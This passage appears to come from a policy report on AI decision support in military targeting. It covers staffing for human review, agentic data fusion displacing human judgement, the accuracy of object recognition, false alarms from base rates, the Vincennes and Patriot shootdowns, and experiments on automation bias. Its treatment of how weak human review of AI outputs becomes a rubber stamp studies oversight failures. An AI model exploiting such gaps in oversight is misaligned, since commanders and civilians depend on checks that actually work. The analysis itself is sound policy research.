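| Three minutes for every target, as in Airwars's story | 50 | 2 |

Eighty-three people is not many for the American military, so critics can't claim that careful checking is impossible at this rate, although lawyers and specialists in civilian harm are scarcer than analysts. Their better argument is that careful checking would use up the staff savings that supporters advertise. If all 20 people in a cell like the one at Scarlet Dragon did nothing but check targets around the clock, each target would get 29 minutes of one person's time. At the 1,000 decisions an hour that the Army hopes for, spending two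 hours on each would take 2,000 people working at once, the same number that Maven is supposed to have made unnecessary. Many of those decisions would be quick dismissals, so the number needed would be lower, but still far above 20.

Forty people on duty around the clock would review only 480 of each day's 1,000 targets, leaving 520 waiting after the first day. Commanders could then hold back strikes, find more staff or shorten the check, and critics expect them to shorten the check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that this mismatch in speed turns supervision into rubber-stamping, and proposes a legal minimum time for each decision. A minimum would suit strikes on bunkers but be useless in missile defence. The law would also have to require officers to use the time, because they could otherwise let it pass without opening the file.

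Supporters can answer that staff need not do all this work during the war. Many targets, especially in the first days, come from lists that planners spent months or years preparing, so they need only a fresh check before a strike. This argument is strong for runways but weaker for buildings that may have changed hands. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though the Pentagon has not finished its investigation. The argument also weakens as a war goes on, because the prepared list runs out and more of the targets are ones nobody had studied beforehand.

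Another possibility is to match the check to the risk, as the table's 52-person arrangement does. It gives a half-hour recheck to 700 prepared targets, two hours to 200 new ones in empty country and five hours to 100 new ones near civilians. The total work falls by more than a third, while the new targets near civilians get more than twice the review time. Some of the Senate bills, as Just Security describes them, take a similar approach. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to people for extra review, and the bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would sort AI capabilities by how much human judgement they need.

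Tiers have a weakness because a person or program must sort the targets, probably using the same data that identified them. If software mistakes a fishing boat for an attack craft on an empty stretch of sea, that mistake makes the boat a target and also makes it look low-risk, so it would get the short check. Staff could guard against this by giving the full two hours to a random sample from the low-risk tier and counting the errors.

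Machines can also do some of the checking. A program can compare every proposed target with the no-strike list, flag any file whose newest photograph is two years old, or look for signs of civilians that a tired analyst would miss. An article in Just Security on targeting software that fails to recognise protected emblems, such as the red cross, treats such checks as a feasible precaution that militaries are ignoring. Both sides should give the idea more attention, since the speed that produces the queue could also help to shorten it. But Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* finds a gap between claims that decision-support software reduces civilian harm and what happens in practice. An automatic check also adds little if it relies on the same faulty record as the software that proposed the target.

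Some supporters would question the two hours themselves. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Deptula doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against an opponent like China, given the pace and scale of such a war. The Pentagon, in its plan for reducing civilian harm, insists that its methods can scale up to such a war. If Deptula is right, a big war would involve less checking per target with or without AI. The law's "feasible" standard would allow some of that reduction, but not if a staff had time to check and used it to find more targets.

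### When software decides what the evidence means

Jovana Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that some kinds of AI take over the important judgements before the evidence reaches the person who approves the strike. Hiring 83 checkers would not address this concern.

The argument concerns agents built on large language models. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans its own steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, and checks the results, continuing until it judges the goal met. Davidovic is most worried about agents that do data fusion, which means combining reports from many sources into one picture. Older fusion software follows rules that people wrote or trained into it beforehand. An agent can decide when to collect more evidence and when to consult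 a human. It also decides what an ambiguous report means and which of two conflicting sources to believe. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals of its own, and its memory of earlier cases affects how it treats the next one.

Suppose a commander asks such an agent to find the boats that have been attacking merchant ships. The agent treats a radar track and a camera sighting as the same craft, although their speeds differ slightly. It sends a drone to look at one boat and leaves another alone. It has a record of earlier attackers setting out from a certain harbour, so it accepts weaker evidence against a boat from there. The officer in charge then sees one boat, a tidy summary and a recommendation, and approves the recommendation.

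Davidovic would say that the officer caused the strike but that the officer's judgement does not explain it. She requires, at minimum, that human judgement be a key part of an ordinary explanation of why this target was hit and not another. Data fusion and intelligence analysis usually supply most of that explanation. If an AI agent does both, human judgement is no longer part of the explanation, even though a human approved the attack. Programming the agent to consult a person at fixed points would not fully solve the problem, because a language model would still interpret the instruction.

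She compares the military officer to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. Anyone asking why would look first at what the police officer left out and would hardly consider the prosecutor's signature.

The comparison is persuasive about a prosecutor who only signs. But prosecutors can ask for the rest of the file, and the duty of precaution seems to oblige a military officer to do the same. In reply to a similar objection, Davidovic argues that nobody could follow an agent's huge number of small decisions in real time, so any overseer would need another AI tool, which would add its own interpretation. That is convincing for the agent's work as a whole. An officer checking one boat has the smaller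 task of seeing the evidence the agent discarded about that boat and what it assumed about the rest. Two hours might be enough for that if the software kept the records, but three minutes would not be.

A harder objection is that commanders have always relied on information that somebody else selected. The general in charge of the 2003 cell did not read every intercept either. Davidovic doesn't require a human decision at every step, so the difference must be who selects the information. An analyst who leaves out an alibi can explain why and take the blame. Clark adds that conventional planning staff have varied expertise and check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached the same decision. Stanley takes the opposite view of Maven, describing its tools as built to "amplify human judgment". Both descriptions could be accurate for different tools.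 A search that finds an analyst ten times as many relevant reports amplifies judgement, while an agent that reads the reports and gives the analyst a conclusion replaces some of it.

Davidovic also accepts that testing before deployment is a form of human judgement, but thinks it is too remote to explain a particular strike once the agent has set its own sub-goals and changed its plan. She therefore disagrees with the *War on the Rocks* position, at least for agents.

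Davidovic says it is unclear how far militaries have taken such agents, so it is uncertain how much of this describes current targeting. Her main example, Anduril's battle-management platform Lattice, has no publicly known language model at its core. She relies partly on stated plans, including the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She also exempts simpler software, and thinks human involvement can reduce the risks of object recognition. Her argument therefore does not cover Maven's yellow boxes, but the newer tools that draft courses of action or infer an enemy's intent come closer to what she describes.

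Davidovic thinks that where agents do the fusing, final human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing", and that insisting on it distracts from measures that might work. This puts her at odds with other critics, including Human Rights Watch, and with most of the bills in Congress, which treat human control as the main safeguard. She considers a ban unrealistic and recommends tougher testing, along with guardrails that don't depend on a language model's interpretation.

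A bill in Congress from two Democrats and a Republican might meet her standard. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If a helicopter crew flew out to the boat, saw nets and fish and called off the attack, human judgement would plainly explain the outcome. But the flight would take longer than clicking to approve a target, and a headquarters may have few sources left that no AI has sorted, translated or labelled.

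## How reliably AI identifies contacts

How much people have to check the software's work depends on how often it is wrong about what it has found. No single accuracy figure can show this, because identification consists of several tasks, and software that does one very well may do the next badly.

### From a detection to an identity

To identify the boat near the strait, the software first has to separate it from its background. In a camera picture, a model trained on labelled examples draws a box around anything that looks like a boat. In radar data, the software looks for echoes that stand out from the surrounding sea. A more sensitive setting picks up smaller boats but also more waves. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys work on synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed pictures from a moving aircraft or satellite. The survey distinguishes this detection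 stage from classification, which assigns each detected object to a type.

The software also has to work out which reports belong to the same object. If the radar sweeps every ten seconds, a boat doing 20 knots moves about 100 metres between sweeps. The software predicts the boat's new position and adds the closest report within a margin of error to the boat's track. A report that fits no track starts a new one. This step, called association, is easy with one boat on an empty sea, but among fishing boats 100 metres apart, several pairings of reports and tracks fit about equally well, and the software can attach the attacker's history to a fishing boat. When two sensors disagree slightly about position, the software can also show one boat as two tracks, which is a known cause of friendly fire.

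Classification usually produces a score for each type, such as 70 percent for an attack craft and 20 percent for a fishing boat. Staff or software can compare these scores with the contact's broadcasts. Large merchant ships transmit their name, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and military aircraft answer coded friend-or-foe queries. A correct coded reply is strong evidence that a contact is friendly, but a missing reply or AIS signal is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because many small boats carry no transponder, crews can switch AIS off, and friendly equipment breaks. Crews can also send false AIS data. In 2003, a missing reply contributed to a Patriot battery shooting down a British jet.

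Behaviour is the last and weakest clue. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) describes Chinese systems that combine satellite images, AIS and coastal sensors to establish normal patterns of ship traffic, then flag loitering or changes of formation. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, thinks their value lies in early warning, which doesn't require classifying every vessel perfectly. That is a sensible use, because unusual behaviour is often innocent. For example, a fishing boat may loiter because its engine has failed. People also misread intent, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

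Johnson and colleagues scored eight AI methods against each of their 28 naval functions to find which methods suited each function. They used four criteria: the type of output the function needs, what training data exist, how far a person must be able to follow the machine's reasoning, and the number of inputs. Each method received plus one, zero or minus one on each criterion.

The team judged clustering, which groups similar data points, best for initial detection and for building tracks. For classifying and identifying contacts, it chose logistic regression, which turns measurements such as speed and size into a probability, and association, which here means searching data for if-then rules, not matching reports to tracks. It also judged association best for validation. It did not choose neural networks for any of the 28 functions.

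The team scored the methods by its own judgement and did not measure their accuracy on real contacts, so its result is a design argument, not a finding about performance. In practice, Maven's image recognition takes the opposite approach. It uses deep learning, or large neural networks, because simpler methods do badly on raw pictures. This creates the problem the naval team worried about, because an analyst can see the label "attack craft" but usually can't find out why the software applied it.

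### Air, sea and land

Air contacts leave the least time for identification. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound reaches a ship about a minute and a half after it comes over the horizon 15 nautical miles away. An airliner at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute. But the sky is fairly empty, and airliners mostly follow known routes and broadcast who they are.

The case for using automation to gain speed is strongest in missile defence, but identifying contacts there is harder because several objects may fly close together. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, published a notice inviting companies to offer AI that would fuse scattered sensor data into a current picture of space and missile threats. According to the notice, existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart, tracking emerging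 threats and keeping threat models up to date (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

A boat doing 30 knots takes ten minutes to cover five nautical miles, which may be long enough to send a drone or radio its crew. Contacts at sea are hard to identify because waves hide small craft from radar and some civilian vessels have no transponders. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson says people expect the military to accept more risk of error in a Pacific naval war than in a land war, especially one in a city. She has heard the argument that civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so an algorithm would only need to detect that something was there. That might be true in the open ocean, but not in a strait that tankers and fishing boats are still using.

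On land, the time ranges from minutes for a launcher to weeks for a bunker. Buildings and trees hide objects, military and civilian trucks use the same roads, and none of them broadcasts an identity. In the fictional case from Airwars, object recognition uses size and gait to classify four people loading crates as military-aged males, but even a correct label wouldn't show that they are fighters.

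### What the published tests measured

Published figures for Maven's early accuracy seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its trials in 2017. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, because an algorithm can find 80 percent of the vehicles in a video and still draw most of its boxes around things that aren't vehicles.

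The best-known comparison between AI and people dates from 2024. According to Bloomberg figures that Nordot repeats, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, falling to 30 percent in snow. These figures are dated. When American staff began using Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, its algorithms were not suited to snow or tanks, and Manson describes engineers gathering new images and retraining the algorithms overnight. Because Maven can change that quickly, it could be much better by now, or better only in the places where it has recently worked.

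No accuracy figure for Maven from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports an official statistic that computer vision helped analysts sort 40 percent more imagery in a year. This figure measures the volume of imagery sorted, not the accuracy of the detections.

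The Pentagon itself may not have complete figures on reliability. Its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it has not added enough staff or facilities to evaluate them. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), the developers' own safety tests don't cover military decision support. Both criticisms concern language models more than the vision models that label images.

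Open research gives better evidence, though about other software. The usual radar benchmark, MSTAR, contains ten types of military vehicle. In its standard test, the radar looks down at 17 degrees for the training images and 15 degrees for the test images, so the two sets are very similar (*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, 2025). Harder versions use angles of 30 or 45 degrees.

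Results on the easy version of the MSTAR test can be misleading. In an experiment reported in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (November 2026), researchers blanked out the middle of each MSTAR radar image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the missing vehicle. The network still named the right vehicle type 73.3 percent of the time, about seven times the rate of guessing. It had learned to recognise the ground, presumably because the vehicle types had stood in different spots when the radar recorded them.

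The same researchers then used a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which shows vehicles in several settings. With the background removed, the network was right 87.3 percent of the time in familiar scenes and 30.8 percent in new ones. With the background left in, it was right 22.8 percent of the time in new scenes. Reliance on the background therefore accounts for only eight points of the lost accuracy, and something else about the new scenes causes most of the drop. The best published result on comparable images is 33.6 percent. The test is hard, since guessing would be right only 2.5 percent of the time, but a commander who had seen only the 87.3 percent figure would greatly overestimate the network's accuracy in new scenes.

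Accuracy also depends on how specific the labels are. Militaries have few radar images of enemy vehicles, so *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) tests networks trained on simulated ones. Training on images from the better of two simulators gave 86 percent accuracy, and combining both added 1.6 points. The networks mistook a fifth of the T-72 tanks for T-62s, an older Soviet model of similar size. Counting the two as one class raised accuracy to 92 percent. Pierson writes that an intelligence analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but targeting can depend on telling a T-72 from a T-90.

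*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests ready-made detectors on new military images, including small and partly hidden objects. The researchers merged tanks, trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class so that they could use civilian training data. A high score on that test would therefore show that a detector can find vehicles, but not that it can tell a bus from a tank.

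General-purpose AI models are also better at finding aircraft than at identifying them. *AI Can Count Aircraft from Space. Understanding Them Requires a World Model* (Tanner, 2026) describes a test of nine models, without special training, on 300 satellite images. The best model counted aircraft with nearly 88 percent accuracy but sorted them into seven categories with only about 55 percent accuracy. Most of the others sorted them with 25 to 33 percent accuracy. The models often confused large and small airliners. Tanner, who works for the data company Innodata, attributes the errors to a lack of physical understanding. But the models also had no information about the scale of the images, and early results from a follow-up suggest that better prompts help. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

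### Why most alarms can be false

When hostile contacts are rare, most of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier can be false. Suppose sensors around the strait pick up 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time on hostile and harmless contacts alike. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 hostile contacts and 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about 16 percent of its 59 alarms are correct, a share known as its precision. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, because software that labelled every contact harmless would be 99 percent accurate while missing every hostile one.

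Precision is the share of flagged contacts that are hostile. It equals *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of all contacts that are hostile, *h* is the share of hostile contacts the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of harmless contacts it flags by mistake. If *p* is 1 percent, *h* is 95 percent and *f* is 5 percent, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 99 before the classifier flags it. The classifier is 19 times as likely to flag a hostile contact as a harmless one, so a flag raises the odds to 19 to 99, which is a precision of about 16 percent.

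If a second sensor of the same quality makes errors independently of the first, it multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99. The table shows the results when the staff act only on contacts that both sensors flag. In the middle rows, the second sensor sometimes repeats the first one's answer for some shared reason and is otherwise independent.

| Second sensor | Contacts flagged | Hostile among them | Precision |
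|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 9.5 | 16% |
| Errors fully independent | 11.5 | 9.0 | 78% |
| Repeats the first in a tenth of cases | 16 | 9.1 | 56% |
| Repeats the first in half of cases | 35 | 9.3 | 26% |
| Always repeats the first | 59 | 9.5 | 16% |

Even a small overlap in the causes of error removes much of the gain from requiring two sources to agree. Shared causes are common, for example when two cameras look through the same haze, two models learn from the same pictures, or two intelligence reports rest on one intercepted call. A camera and a radio intercept are more likely to fail for different reasons. But if the sensors are independent, requiring agreement means the staff would miss about one hostile boat in ten instead of one in twenty, which a ship's captain under attack might reasonably refuse to accept.

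The result depends just as heavily on the area being searched. If half the contacts in an area are hostile, the same classifier has a precision of 95 percent. This supports the planners who would accept more risk in a part of the ocean that civilians are believed to have left, provided that belief is correct.

Software with a precision of 16 percent can still be useful. Here it cuts 1,000 contacts to 59 while missing, on average, half of one hostile boat. If a proper check takes two person-hours, the staff need 118 person-hours instead of 2,000. That makes the software a very good guide to where people should look, but using the 59 contacts as a target list would be disastrous.

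### How identification goes wrong

Unfamiliar conditions are the most obvious cause of errors. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that had worked well on data from a sensor looking for a single missile from an oblique angle. But it was right only about 25 percent of the time on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson was more worried that the program's confidence stayed at 90 percent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

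Confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the contacts with a score of 90 percent turn out to be what the label says. Simpson's example failed because the sensor and angle had changed, but a score can also become wrong when only the mix of contacts changes. If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless boats, a score of 95 percent for "hostile" may be calibrated for that mix. In the strait, where one contact in a hundred is hostile, the same evidence justifies a score of only 16 percent. Unless somebody has corrected the score for local conditions, an officer sees "95 percent" on the screen and can't tell that it is too high. Pierson, who wants much wider use of computer vision, concedes that there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty.

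Reference data go out of date. Armies modify their vehicles and change their camouflage, so a model trained on a fixed set of pictures gets worse unless engineers keep retraining it. Software can also match a photograph of a building to the right database entry when that entry is outdated, as seems to have happened with the school in Minab. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for people to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. These services would be an inexpensive and fairly independent second source.

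The enemy chooses decoys to cause mistakes, so a model's performance on ordinary images is weak evidence of how it will perform against them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that in February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit was still looking for sensors that could distinguish decoys from real missiles. In simulations for Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), no model succeeded with any consistency against camouflaged vehicles or vehicles surrounded by decoys.

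People fail at the same tasks, and critics of the software sometimes compare it with an analyst who never gets tired. Manson says that before Maven, five people might watch drone video all day and still miss a lot. Kraus says that during one early raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even the soldiers in the 2024 comparison failed to identify about one tank in six. That comparison gives no false-alarm rate for either side, so it can't show whose target list would have contained more mistakes. The base-rate problem also applies to people. An analyst who was right 84 percent of the time on every contact in the strait would raise 167 alarms, 158 of them false.

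The software and the soldiers could still do better together than either does alone. If their errors on tanks were independent, both would miss the same tank 6 percent of the time (16 percent of 40 percent). That figure applies only if the soldier looks at the picture without knowing the software's answer, but in Maven the analyst normally sees the software's yellow box first.

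## Whether a human check catches the machine's mistakes

Supporters and critics of AI targeting mostly agree that a strike is safer if a person has reviewed the software's output, but they disagree about whether that person will have enough time. The evidence that review makes strikes safer is mixed. Reviewers can accept output without checking it adequately (automation bias) or reject output they should have trusted (algorithm aversion).

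The best-documented failures involve the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems. Both predate modern machine learning, but their operators, like Maven users, had to decide quickly whether to trust what was on the screen.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected it, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

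The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces how the crew mistook an airliner for a fighter. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s used. The code probably came from a plane on the ground, because the operator had aimed the query at the airfield and the aim did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The ship received that code only once, while the airliner kept transmitting a civilian one. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor look for the flight in the airline timetable, but the sailor couldn't find it because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late.

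Shortly before Rogers fired, a crew member who relayed tracking information began reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have seen the climb on his own console, but he passed on the reports without looking. Three others on watch also believed that the plane was descending, though the investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress reject data that don't fit what they expect.

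Another explanation puts some of the blame on the software. According to an account repeated in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet that really was descending. Rogers asked about the old number, so the answer he got correctly described the jet rather than the airliner. This is a secondary source. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of Central Command, blamed stress and fatigue instead.

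Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude, speed and civilian code, but the crew had to work out what they meant. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. It therefore goes too far to say, as people often do, that the crew overruled a machine that had identified an airliner.

Crowe and Crist also disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, because the plane was flying straight at the ship, had not answered warnings and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. But according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds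 before the launch. A crew could therefore reach a different conclusion from the available evidence, at least if it was not also directing a gun battle.

On the Vincennes, extra people made the crew more confident but gave them no new information. Several of them could have caught the error by glancing at a number, but they relied on what a colleague had said. To fix this, Crowe proposed showing the most important data, including whether a contact was climbing or descending, on the large screen that the captain was already watching.

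### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they trusted a system that was wrong. On 22 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery had been watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards it.

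According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many models from around the world. The Tornado met those criteria as it descended to land. It also failed to answer the battery's friend-or-foe query, probably because its transponder had lost power without alerting the aircrew.

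The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

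Commanders responded by adding a human check. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a "second look" before anything fired. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, later led the Army laboratory's study of the accidents. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no real missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

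In Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch. Their matching reports made the operators increasingly confident. The human check failed in both this account and Hawley's. The officer in Hawley's version did not know that the order would fire a missile, whereas the officers in Central Command's version knew what they were doing but relied on confirmation that was no better than the original mistake.

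The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot batteries also mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, which is a tiny number relative to the flights but almost one in five of the batteries' 11 engagements. The same base-rate problem makes most alarms false when hostile boats are rare.

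The board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley is less hopeful about this because people are poor at supervising a machine that is almost always right. He quotes an Army general who described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The Army has since added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests.

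*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Navy's use of Aegis with the Army's use of Patriot. The two systems had similar automatic functions, but the Navy taught its crews to rely on human judgement and the Army taught its crews to rely on the system. Both approaches led to fatal errors, so neither guarantees safety. The comparison does not show that they are equally dangerous, because it rests on a few accidents in different wars and does not count how often each system got things right.

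Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier stage, when the military buys and develops software. His cases include the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot accidents. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer's tracking became less precise after it had run continuously for a long time. Specialists had already written a fix, but they did not prioritise it because they didn't expect crews to go so long without a restart. Even an attentive operator could hardly have corrected that fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argue that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system enters service.

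### What the experiments found

Accidents are a biased sample because nobody investigates the occasions when a reviewer catches an error. Experiments can count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten test rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the source of the advice, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

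Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those who knew a little more, and 16 percent among those who knew most. A little knowledge of AI therefore seems to make people more willing to defer to it. The harder rounds raised the rate by about three percentage points, but they hid more of the aircraft and also allowed less time, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

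People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than tossing a coin, and about half the advice was correct.

A newer experiment separates good advice from bad. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all university-educated civilians no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. For trials with wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

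These figures probably make the participants look more resistant than they were. There were only two possible answers, so wrong AI advice could change someone's mind only if their first answer was right. The cadets had answered 77 percent of practice questions correctly and the civilians 52 percent. If each group did as well in the test as in practice, roughly one cadet in ten and one civilian in three gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. These estimates are rough, but they are more useful than the original figures to a commander assessing a reviewer.

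The experiment does not show how often people wrongly overrule good AI advice. Both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure seems to include people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have left out all the trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed.

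The cadets' results are encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think training may explain them, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, who had taken the test three years earlier. They were also volunteers at a computer rather than tired officers in a war. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, although giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would be sensible with a real system.

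Most importantly, everyone in these experiments had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, whereas Maven's analysts normally see it first. Neither experiment tested what happens when people see the advice first, have a heavy workload or are given explanations by the AI. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that independent verification was among the most effective ways to reduce automation bias. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

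Better software can also make people worse at checking it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Hawley saw the same thing in Patriot crews, whose confidence grew after the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

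The best-known claim about hasty checks in a recent war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* reported in April 2024 that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Anonymous sources told the magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, that officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence in the early weeks of the war. In the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he or she spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male.

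The Israeli military disputes this. It says that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law (The Conversation, *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*), that the software's output is only advisory, and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the problem to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept, citing later reporting in the Washington Post.

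The accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because the military describes what analysts must do and the source describes what one person did. Neither establishes how long reviews usually took, and the military does not appear to have published review times or rejection rates.

If the 20 seconds were typical, checking all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours of work. The Inquirer also repeats +972's claim that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list. Checking a target's sex would catch very few of these errors, however long it took, because it cannot distinguish a militant from a man with a similar name or phone record. If Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders knowingly accepted a certain error rate, the main problem was the threshold they chose, which an analyst reviewing one name could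 not fix.

### How many errors get through

If the machine's error rate is *e* and reviewers miss a share *m* of its errors, they wrongly approve *e* × *m* of all identifications. Suppose the machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases. If reviewers miss one error in ten, they wrongly approve 0.5 percent of all identifications. If haste makes them miss eight in ten, that rises to 4 percent, close to the 5 percent that would get through with no review.

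Any measure of human review has to count the correct identifications that reviewers reject as well as the errors they miss, because a reviewer who rejected everything would miss no errors but would be useless. The table uses illustrative rates for 1,000 identifications, of which 50 are wrong.

| Review | Wrong ones approved | Good ones rejected | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
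| None | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| Careful: misses 1 error in 10, rejects 1 good one in 20 | 5 | 48 | 0.6% |
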